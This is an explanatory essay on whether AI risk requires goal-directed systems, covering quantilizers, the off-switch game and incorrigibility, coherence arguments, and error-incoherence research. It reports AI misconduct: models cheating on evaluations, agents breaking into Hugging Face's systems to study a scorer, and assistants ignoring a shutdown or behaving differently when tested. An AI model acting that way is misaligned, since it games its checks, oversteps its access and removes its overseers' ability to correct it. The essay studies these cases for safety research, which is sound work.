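An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule it out, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers to favour it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

This problem disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, so an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power has a strong reason to seek it, unless failure would be very bad or the agent already expects to do well. In a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky, the theory predicts much less. So greater capability and reach make an agent more likely to seek power,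 as well as more harmful if it does.

An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer, which is how step 4 of the Misspecified Goal argument describes an AI system and the people around it.

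### A good action instead of the best one

A quantilizer pursues a goal by picking at random from the top-scoring actions, rather than always taking the best one. In Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), the agent starts from a base policy, such as what an ordinary person might do. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the base policy's probability, then picks among them in proportion to how likely the base policy is to take each.

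Any action that survives becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. (An action on the borderline may become somewhat less likely than that.) So no action ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and for any cost that is never negative:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) × base policy's expected cost

Suppose that once in every 100,000 dinners, ordinary cooks make a mistake that loses Alice 1,000 points, an average loss of 0.01 points per dinner. An assistant that picks from the best 1% of what such cooks would do has an expected loss of at most 1 point per dinner. If it picks from the best 10% (q = 10%), the limit is 0.1 points. A maximiser whose proxy scored such a mistake highest would lose her 1,000 points every evening. The bound holds even if Alice can't name any dangerous dishes in advance.

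The quantilizer's safety depends on the base policy being safe. If the base policy does something terrible one time in 50, the 1% quantilizer may do it every time. The bound also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If the assistant picks from the better half at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of 20 actions can become up to 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as under the base policy. Picking from the best half of complete 20-step plans would keep the factor at 2, but the assistant would have to consider whole plans. A large q also limits what the agent can achieve, as low optimisation pressure does in Goldilocks' law. For example, the agent would be unlikely to find a cure for cancer among the things people ordinarily try.

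A quantilizer still ranks actions by their results and changes its choice when the results change, so it is goal-directed to a considerable degree. If its base policy is safe and its task is short, the expected harm has a known limit even when its goal is badly wrong. But harm doesn't require full maximisation, since the agents that stopped on the ramp were far from perfect maximisers.

### An assistant that might be wrong

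An agent may also be less dangerous if it is unsure of its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analyse this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose Alice's assistant plans to replace her weekly shopping with a subscription. The plan is worth either +10 or −10 to her, and the assistant assigns probability p to +10. It can go ahead, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and let Alice decide whether to switch it off.

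If Alice always decides correctly, waiting is worth 10p, because she allows the good plan and blocks the bad one. Going ahead is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. If Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10p − 10e. The assistant should therefore wait if e is less than 1 − p, which means Alice is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is.

| Assistant's confidence p | Going ahead | Waiting, if Alice never errs | Waiting is better if Alice errs less than |
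|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

The assistant always aims to do what is best for Alice, and it does so by letting her decide whether to switch it off. An agent that is certain about what is best for her gains nothing by waiting for her decision, so it goes ahead if waiting has any disadvantage. Certainty therefore seems to be a condition for danger.

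But the assistant may learn the wrong model of Alice's preferences. Suppose the subscription has a 60% chance of being good for her, but the assistant's model leaves out her dislike of subscriptions, so it is 99% sure the subscription is good. It also knows that she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. It therefore thinks she is more likely to be wrong than it is, and goes ahead without waiting for her decision. It expects to gain 9.8 for her but gains only 2 on average, when waiting would have gained 5.5. If Alice reaches for the switch, Bayes' rule lowers the assistant's confidence only to 84%, so it concludes that she is probably making a mistake. With the right model, its confidence would have dropped to 7%.

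In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed scenarios in which an error in the agent's model of the reward removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. More evidence about Alice may not help, because if the model excludes her real preferences, the assistant can become steadily more confident in a wrong answer. The off-switch game therefore replaces a slightly wrong objective with a model of people that may be slightly wrong, which is an improvement only if the model allows for enough uncertainty about what they want.

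### Cheating on tests in 2025 and 2026

Language models now cheat in ways that the agents that Pan and colleagues studied could not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see exactly how they were scored.

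The scoring was a proxy that was right in almost all cases and badly wrong in a few. The models found a different loophole in each task, which looks goal-directed, at least within a single task. The damage was limited to misleading results because the models could affect little beyond the test.

These results also bear on Thorstad's doubt that advanced systems would misread their instructions as badly as older examples suggest. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer quickly, it would give everybody tumours for research, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. But when METR asked o3 whether its cheating was what the user had intended, it answered no all ten times. A model can correctly identify what people want and still do something else, so its answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do when it is trying to raise a score.

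By June 2026, cheating had made it hard to measure what a model could do. In a post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves 4 tasks in 10 honestly, passes 3 by cheating and fails 3. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if you leave those runs out.

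The following month, OpenAI agents cheating in a cybersecurity evaluation caused harm outside it by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks.

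As far as METR's account shows, the agents had the ordinary objective of doing well in an evaluation, which was flawed because it gave them a reason to study the scorer. Their behaviour looks goal-directed, since information about the scorer was useful to them only as a means to something else. Tarsney's framework predicts such a subgoal, because free information never reduces the lotteries available to an agent and often adds to them. The agents needed the skill to break in and a route out of the test, but not a plan for the distant future or anything like absolute power. Without that route, their efforts to study the scorer would have spoiled only an evaluation.

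The agents in the evaluation were apparently unsure how the scorer worked, but that uncertainty didn't make them cautious either. They tried to find out without asking anyone. Alice's assistant, by contrast, lets her decide because it is unsure what she wants and she can tell it. Uncertainty about its objective leads an agent to defer to people only if the objective is to do what those people want.

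## Can a system that pursues no goal be dangerous?

A system can do harm without pursuing a goal. Suppose a timer opens the cooling valve of a chemical tank for ten minutes every hour. One day the operators run a hotter reaction and forget to change the setting, and the tank bursts. This could have killed people, yet the timer pursued no goal. It did not respond to the temperature, and it would not have prevented anyone from opening the valve by hand.

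Anyone who hopes to avoid the danger by building systems without goals needs only the narrower claim that a slightly wrong objective doesn't lead to *adversarial* harm unless the system is goal-directed. Adversarial harm continues by new means when people try to stop it. If a system without goals is overheating the tank, an operator who notices can end the danger by opening the valve. An agent trying to overheat the tank might close the valve again, or falsify the temperature reading so that nobody noticed.

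### When random behaviour is safe

In Marklund and colleagues' information theorem, random behaviour counts as safe by definition, but whether it is safe in practice depends on what the system controls. Suppose a broken controller presses one of 20 buttons at random every minute. If one of the buttons drains the cooling water, the controller has a 95% chance of pressing it within an hour. If draining the water instead takes ten particular presses in a row, the controller will need about 20 million years on average to make them by chance. An agent that had a use for draining the water could look up the sequence and enter it in ten minutes.

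Random behaviour is most dangerous where a disaster is only a step or two away, as it can be in a power station or an aircraft. Taking control of a country requires a long series of steps that fit together, which a system acting at random will practically never find.

Natural selection can find such a series without any goal. Bacteria keep overcoming drugs, although no bacterium is trying to. The few that happen to survive one drug multiply, and the same happens with the next. This harm looks adversarial because the population changes in response to whatever people do. Similarly, if developers repeatedly discarded the AI models that failed a safety test and built on the rest, they might end up with models whose faults the test can't detect. You could save the narrower claim by calling the whole population of bacteria goal-directed, but then you would have to accept that a goal-directed system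 can consist entirely of parts that pursue no goal.

### Instructions, corrections and short tasks

Shah hoped that developers could build safe behaviour into the way a system reasons, so that it would not make sense to ask what happens if its utility function is slightly wrong. He did not claim to know how to do this. But each of his three designs has to learn something from people, and can learn it slightly wrong.

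One design follows instructions and interprets them with common sense, which it could do by learning human norms. Shah thinks norms are probably much easier to infer than human values, since most people pick up norms very accurately. If Alice's assistant gets a norm wrong, it may telephone a shopkeeper at midnight. When she tells it to stop, it stops, because it has also learned that people may change their instructions. An error in that last norm would be much worse, because the assistant might not stop when told to.

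Developers could also build this design as an agent that maximises how well it follows orders while avoiding anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy. Such an agent has a reason to look for harmful plans that people would not recognise as crazy. Shah mentions this version and says he doesn't want it, because it brings back the worry about getting the goal slightly wrong.

Shah's next design is a corrigible system, which helps people correct it or switch it off. He cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who developed the idea, for an explanation. If a corrigible assistant is wrong about Alice's taste in food, she can correct it. An error about correction itself would be dangerous, for instance if the assistant had learned to accept corrections only when Alice seems well informed. It is hard to say how much error of this kind would be tolerable. Wei Dai, a regular participant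 in the forum debate, wrote that he found corrigible agents really confusing to think about compared with goal-directed ones. Shah strongly agreed, and called this the biggest downside of trying to build agents that aren't goal-directed.

Shah considers the assistant in the off-switch game, which is unsure what Alice wants and learns it from her, a borderline case because its goal comes from somebody else. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compared an assistant that studies its owner in order to help her with one that studies a racing car in order to make it faster. He saw no deep difference between them, except that helping the owner doesn't seem to create dangerous subgoals. But he wondered how anyone could ensure that the assistant has that goal, and not a proxy that differs from it in new situations. Shah thought this was a reasonable criticism. He considered it quite likely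 that the assistant's way of inferring preferences from behaviour would be inaccurate. It would then learn some other goal, and the result could be catastrophic.

Shah's third design divides work among bounded services. One service might spend an hour writing a plan, while another spends an hour carrying out one step and leaves instructions for the next. Each service may be goal-directed, but only for its hour. If the planner's objective slightly overrates some kind of step, the planner gains nothing by protecting itself against a correction made the next day, and people can inspect its plan before anyone uses it.

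A short horizon limits what an agent cares about, but not how much it can do in that time. Shah himself thought that very powerful optimisation over a single day was probably unsafe. If a service ran 1,000 copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person, it would do about 270 years of human work in a day. In that time it could break into many computers if that helped with the day's task. Services with no long-term goals of their own could also pursue one together if each scored well by leaving instructions that led the next one further in the same direction.

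### Copying people

An imitator does what it predicts a particular person would do. Shah gave it as an example of an agent that isn't goal-directed, and a small error in its predictions usually does little harm. Suppose an imitator of Alice departs from her behaviour at most once in 1,000 actions in the kinds of situation she gets into. Over 20 actions, the chance that it departs at all is at most 2%. A search for the highest score can steer an agent's mistakes towards the worst possible action, but an imitator does no such search. After one mistake, though, it may face situations that Alice never gets into, where its error rate could be much higher.

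Wei Dai objected that people are often goal-directed. To predict what such a person would do in a new situation, an imitator seemingly has to do the same sort of computation, which would make it goal-directed too. He thought an imitator that can't handle new situations is more like a tool than an agent. Shah replied that an imitator could at least be no more goal-directed than a human, and humans are not entirely goal-directed. He also expected it to pursue fewer instrumental subgoals than the person it copies, because it would be unsure what that person would do.

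Suppose the imitator comes across a kind of resource it has never seen. If it is confident that Alice would take the resource, it takes it. Otherwise it can watch her or ask her. This requires a method of imitation that tracks its own uncertainty, and Shah admitted that the usual methods would just extrapolate somehow. An imitator built with those methods might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it so that nobody could have it.

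Another participant pointed out a difference that seems more important, which is that extra capability makes a goal-directed person better at achieving their own aims but is only supposed to make an imitator better at copying the same person. Wei Dai may be right about the computation, but extra capability doesn't make a faithful imitator pursue Alice's goals any harder than she does.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that an AI system which only imitates people could still surpass them, because it can run many copies of itself in parallel and pass information between them quickly. If it had also copied the ordinary human drive for self-preservation or human moral flaws, it could be seriously dangerous.

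An approval-directed agent takes the action that it expects Alice to rate most highly, rather than copying her, so it can find good actions that she would never have thought of. Wei Dai considered this much riskier than imitation, because searching for the highest estimated approval is an adversarial process. The search can find actions that the estimate rates too highly, as well as actions that Alice would approve of but shouldn't.

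Shah asked whether imitation has the same problems, since an imitator copies a person's faults and may also predict her wrongly. Wei Dai answered that a human mind doesn't optimise hard enough to leave the range of actions where its approval is reliable, or that it only thinks of actions within that range. An imitator inherits this restraint. In the earlier example, a proxy scores a million dishes and wrongly gives the highest score to the one that Alice is allergic to. If that proxy is the estimate of her approval, the approval-directed agent serves that dish, because it looks for the highest score. An imitator may be wrong just as often, but it would serve that dish only if it mistakenly predicted that Alice would, and it has no special reason to make that mistake.

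### Answering questions

A system may seem safer if it only answers questions. Byrnes suggested an oracle that searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and then gives its best guess, without ever modelling the effects of its answer. He argued that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require modelling those effects. How to build such an oracle was still an open question. If its objective were slightly wrong, it would give some wrong answers, and people who relied on them might, for example, build an unsafe bridge, but it would not choose those errors for their effects.

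Training can still favour forecasts because of their effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the oracle forecasts survival, but a 95% chance if it forecasts failure, because customers then withdraw their money. The developers reward the oracle whenever a published forecast comes true. A forecast of survival is right 90% of the time and a forecast of failure is right 95% of the time, so training favours the forecast that ruins the bank. The oracle needn't model this effect, because the reward already reflects it. The objective looks only slightly wrong, since it rewards accurate forecasts.

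Bengio and his co-authors propose a design called Scientist AI that is meant to prevent this. One part produces theories that explain the available data, and another calculates the probability of any answer to any question by averaging over those theories. Its training objective does not depend on interactions with the real world. The system can also make its forecasts for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. In that world, the bank's chance of failure is 10% however the forecast is worded.

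Bengio and colleagues defend a strong version of the claim that danger requires goals. They argue that an AI system can cause a loss of control only if it has intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways of acting on the world), and that removing any one of these would deal with most of that risk. Their design removes goal-directedness and also restricts affordances, in case one safeguard fails. Its objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given its data, so a fully trained system cannot choose an answer to serve a goal. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution.

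They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. Their example is a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. If it learns ordinary probabilities, it has no preference. If its developers artificially give one category twice as much weight as another, it does. A short calculation shows what this error would do. If the true probability that an action is harmful is p, and the training objective gives harmful cases double weight, the classifier learns to report

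2p / (1 + p)

| True probability of harm | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |

The reported figure is never more than twice the true one, and further training only brings the classifier closer to the figures in the table. A maximiser with a slightly wrong reward can do more damage as it becomes more capable, whereas this classifier's error has a limit. The classifier also does nothing to make harm more likely. Calling the extra weight a preference therefore extends the word to cover more than choosing actions for their results.

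Averaging over theories provides some further protection. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action is harmless under one and certainly harmful under the other. A system that uses only one theory may assign a 0% chance of harm. Scientist AI should average the two and assign 50%, and a safeguard that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action. But a real system would only approximate these probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the methods at the scale of current frontier models.

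### Who carries out the plan

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, commenting on Shah's post, suggested that programs which prove or disprove statements are the standard example of AI without goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed, but pointed out that you could ask such a program which action maximises some function. Carrying out its answer would then be goal-directed behaviour. Scientist AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results.

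Under the Scientist AI proposal, the system would check its own answers and withhold any that carry too high a risk of harm. The proposal adds that the checker would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that the predictor can honestly predict agents and the results of their actions without being an agent itself. But the paper's guarantees cover only goals that arise inside the predictor, and do not prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

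Yudkowsky makes a more general objection to systems that only propose plans. In a written discussion with Shah and others in late 2021, he argued that if an AI system's plans are powerful enough to save the world, having people carry them out is not much safer than letting the system act itself. He had in mind plans that no human could check, such as megabytes of instructions for building tiny machines. He argued that a system whose plans are too weak to save the world would be of no use for that purpose.

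Shah agreed that very high-impact plans come from reasoning that predicts consequences and looks for ways around obstacles, and that such reasoning is a major source of danger. But he thought it still helps to have people carry out the plans, because a plan can then cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it leads. That raises how intelligent an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, and people might get what they need from AI before it reaches that level.

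Both views seem right, but about different plans. If a planner's objective wrongly ignores water pollution, its best design for a factory may poison a river. Engineers who understand the design will change it, and the document, unlike an agent carrying out its own plan, won't look for another way to get the factory built. If the engineers can't understand the design, they will build the factory and poison the river themselves. The planner will then have done serious harm without resisting anyone. The harm becomes adversarial if the planner's search also took account of how people would react, because a plan whose flaw the engineers can't see is more likely to get built.

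All of these designs also depend on people. Wei Dai told Shah that he was about equally pessimistic about systems with and without goals. One reason was that a system that follows people inherits their problems, since their values may drift or other people may manipulate them. Goal-directed systems also have better-developed theory and may be more efficient, which is a reason to expect people to build them.

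Shah was more optimistic about systems without goals. He expected an adequate solution to be enough, even without proof that it was safe. He also replied that a goal-directed system has to get its goal from people too, so the goal would include their faults. Wei Dai suggested giving such a system the goal of deferring to what idealised humans would want. Real people could in principle tell a system without goals to do the same, but he worried that something might corrupt them first. Shah conceded that a goal-directed system might solve this problem and that it was unclear whether systems without goals could.

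### Random and systematic errors

Whether AI systems tend to fail by pursuing the wrong thing or by pursuing nothing in particular is partly a question for experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats when you give the model the same task many times, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The paper's main measure, error incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

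In the coding tasks, for example, the model's program passes or fails each test. Error incoherence then equals the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed, as these invented models show.

| Results on four tests | Average pass rate | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails all four | 0% | 0 |
| Always passes three and always fails the fourth | 75% | 0 |
| Passes each test 75% of the time | 75% | 0.75 |
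| Passes each test 99% of the time | 99% | 0.99 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, 500 real software problems, and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. Their most consistent finding was that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

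Harder questions take longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but errors were substantially more random in the group with longer reasoning. One critic replied that on some questions a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one, so the result would reflect the questions and not the models.

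The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more random errors on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their consistent error (bias) fell much faster than their random error (variance). The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

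A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, so their errors give little evidence about a capable system that aims at something else. The critic also thought the original paper had been selective in which results on model size it emphasised, since in most of the experiments errors became more consistent or stayed the same as models grew. The researchers disputed parts of this but agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications of the work. Their revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

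"The Hot Mess of AI" suggests that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained. In its example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down even though the system wasn't trying to cause harm. But error incoherence doesn't measure how much harm a system does. It also can't detect a system that behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later, because such a system makes no errors during the tests.

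The distinction between random and systematic errors also doesn't match the distinction between systems with and without goals, because a system can pursue a goal within each run but a different goal each time.

| | Fails in the same way every time | Fails differently each time |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal during a run | the robot that stays on the slope | an agent that pursues a different wrong goal in each run |
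| Pursues no goal | the timer on the cooling valve | the controller that presses random buttons |

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related criticism that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

### If failures become less systematic

Random errors are easier to guard against than systematic ones, because a second copy of the system is unlikely to repeat them. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a disastrous mistake. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If the system acts only when an independent copy chooses the same action, a disaster requires both copies to make the same mistake at the same time, and the chance over 1,000 actions falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the mistake is systematic, the second copy makes it every time too, so the check doesn't reduce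 the risk.

Hägele and colleagues found something similar when they averaged several answers from o4-mini to each question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But they note that averaging is often impractical in the real world, where a system can't take back an action and try again. A plant operator could compare several proposed actions before carrying one out, but this wouldn't help after an action had caused a meltdown.

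If failures become more random as systems become more capable, the main danger will come from long tasks with access to dangerous equipment, and the usual methods of safety engineering should help, such as independent checks, physical locks and human approval for anything irreversible. This trend would also be evidence against the idea that systems learn to pursue goals competently before they learn the right ones. The agent in CoinRun had learned to pursue the wrong goal competently, and it failed very consistently by running past the coin to the end of the level. If failures instead become more systematic, copies of a system will tend to fail together. Developers could reproduce such failures in testing and correct them, unless the system behaves differently when tested.

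Hägele and colleagues expect failures under a slightly wrong objective to become more systematic as models become more capable. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were essentially correct, and that the errors came from models falling short of them. When the objective is wrong, they split the bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. Greater capability should shrink the variance and the model's departure, but it doesn't correct the objective. Their results are therefore more reassuring about goal misgeneralisation than about misspecified rewards, which is why they recommend more work on reward hacking. A clumsy version of the robot on the slope would sometimes wander off and reach the summit by accident, while a more capable one would stay on the slope every day.

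## Must a very capable system be goal-directed?

If very capable systems always have goals, designs without goals are safe only while they are weak. An imitator or a question-answering system might acquire goals as its developers improve it, or it might stop improving at a level that only goal-directed systems can pass. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah separates two reasons to expect goals. Intelligence itself might imply them, or people might be particularly likely to build systems that have them. If only the second is true, people could still build capable systems without goals.

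### The fruit seller's profit

The argument that intelligent systems will have goals starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences cause. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) illustrates these losses with fruit. Suppose Alice's assistant prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10, and a fruit seller offers it three trades.

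| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | apple | $10.00 |
| Apple for quince | quince | $9.99 |
| Quince for pear | pear | $9.98 |
| Pear for apple | apple | $9.97 |

The assistant prefers the result of every trade, but each round leaves it with the apple it started with and three cents less. After 333 rounds it has one cent left. Philosophers call this cycle of trades a money pump.

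The assistant would be safe from the seller if it gave each fruit a single value and always chose the more valuable one. Its present preferences don't allow that, because a quince would have to be worth more than an apple, an apple more than a pear, and a pear more than a quince. According to coherence arguments, which extend this reasoning to uncertain outcomes, an agent can avoid such losses only if it maximises expected utility. For each action, this means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total.

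People couldn't expect to find a money pump that works on an agent much smarter than they are, because the agent could find it too. It would then correct the mistake that the pump exploits, unless correcting it wasn't worth the trouble. So a superintelligent agent should look to people like a maximiser of expected utility. If all such maximisers were dangerous, intelligence alone would be enough to make a system dangerous.

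### A robot that only twitches

Shah rejects the last step, because every possible policy maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be the next action. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Shah gives the example of a robot that just twitches. Suppose it earns 1 for every step at which it twitches and 0 for any other step. No other behaviour can earn more than constant twitching, which earns 10 over ten steps. If the robot stopped once to oil its joints, it would earn 9. The robot therefore maximises expected utility perfectly, and nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to lose it money.

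Unlike a robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible, this robot has no reason to guard its power supply. If somebody smashes it, it lies still and goes on earning 1 per step, because its policy is to lie still after that history.

Someone who co-wrote an earlier paper using this construction pointed out that it needs a small fix if scoring stops when the robot breaks. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a table and will fall off and break if it twitches at step 2. Twitching then earns 2, while stepping back at step 2 and twitching again until step 10 earns 9, so the twitching policy is no longer the best. The fix is to score every step after the robot first departs from that policy as 0, which reduces the total for stepping back to 1.

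Knowing that an agent maximises some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. A slight error in the function also need not be dangerous. Suppose the function gives 1 to histories that Alice would accept and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which she stubs her toe. A perfect maximiser might then let her stub her toe. Shah thinks that slight errors become catastrophic when the function is about some high-level concept and gets that concept wrong. Such functions lead to goal-directed behaviour, but they are a very special kind of utility function.

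One commenter replied that nobody could build most of the other kinds. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10^100 histories of 100 steps. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so it could not hold a policy that stored an arbitrary response to each history. Systems that people can build must follow simpler patterns, and the commenter expected such systems to be closer to having preferences about states of the world. But Shah's robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors, which is very simple and has no goal.

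Yudkowsky later objected that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He said that training usually grades an AI system on later outcomes, so it weeds out strategies that run in circles, as natural selection does in animals. Another participant considered this a perfectly good argument, but said it adds a premise about how people train AI. To show that the premise matters, he imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care about winning and trade only to make the prices show their favourite silly numbers. Anyone who wanted the pretend money could easily take it from them. Someone replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, and traders who cared about it would then set the prices.

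Both are right about the classroom. The teenagers make no mistake by their own standards, so they don't need to change to be coherent. Competition still removes them because it rewards one particular outcome. Similarly, developers who keep only the versions of an AI system that earn the most will discard the others, even if those versions are coherent.

### Pressure from inside

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. Coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, and inventing a utility function that fits the behaviour doesn't show that it does.

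Suppose Alice's assistant buys her a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. She now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one she had for $5. If the assistant wants Alice to have both money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards, though it might instead just enjoy agreeing to offers. Wasting money in this way gives it a reason to make its preferences consistent. Its developers have a similar reason to correct it, and a competing assistant that wastes less may replace it.

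Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it started. For example, an agent might be willing to buy or sell a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones. A trader could then sell it a red ball for fifteen and buy it back for ten. To prevent this loss, the agent is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start valuing twitching. It will then waste less and push the world more consistently in one direction, as a company does under one chief executive rather than three who take turns and disagree. Grace therefore thinks that agents generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

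She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans remain incoherent in some of their choices after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts lists what it would take for an agent to correct itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to bother about.
- The prospect of losing motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different claim. He thought the coherence argument worked if an agent already cared about things and those things were fairly simple, but he denied that an agent must care about anything just because it is superintelligent. It wasn't obvious to him that the language model GPT-3 cared about things, or that a superintelligent expert system would.

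Grace then distinguished having goals weakly from having them strongly. A system has goals weakly if a drive towards some outcome sometimes affects what it does, and strongly if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence pushes agents from weak goals towards strong ones, but probably doesn't push a system that has no goals. Shah thought the step from intelligence to weak goals was the weaker part of the case for AI risk.

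Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when they reach zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and you could prove theorems about them, but a doctor couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to maximise them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that proving health points help doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about that use. His objection applies to Grace's argument where it relies on preferences inside the agent, since she admits it isn't clear what counts as such a preference.

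### The shortest description of a robot

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez tries to repair the link between utility and goals without looking inside the agent. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising expected utility. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the world and works out which action would maximise U. A chess program is easier to predict by asking what you would do to win. This test is similar to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices.

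Fernandez also has a looser version, in which a system *seems* goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. He expects this to be true of most systems more intelligent than you. Shah replied that this test is too broad, because many people can best predict a laptop by assuming it is trying to do something, and laptops won't take over the world. His objection defeats the looser version, which depends on how little the observer knows. It is weaker against the version about the shortest program, but nobody can find that program for a system that doesn't exist yet. Another reader pointed out that if you could calculate an AI system's behaviour well enough to apply the test, you could check directly whether it would deceive you.

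### Why people might build them anyway

A year after his essay, Shah wrote that people would probably build goal-directed agents, but that utility theorems were no reason to think so. He had already examined five other reasons for thinking so.

The most obvious reason to expect goal-directed systems is economic efficiency. People want AI to help them achieve their goals, so they will build systems that pursue those goals. Shah answers that this requires only the person and the AI *together* to be goal-directed. For example, Alice could decide each morning what her AI assistant should do that day. He concedes that the more the assistant's intelligence exceeds hers, the more decisions she should probably leave to it, until the assistant looks mostly goal-directed by itself. Wei Dai added that groups might find it efficient to cooperate by building a shared agent, if each group could verify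 that the agent's goal combined all their values.

Goal-directed systems can also find solutions that no person would have thought of. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, astonished professionals in 2016. Shah thinks this is a good argument for goal-directed AI, since pursuing goals is one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance. He would still look for alternatives, such as a system that learns how humans reason and then reasons the same way for much longer than a human could.

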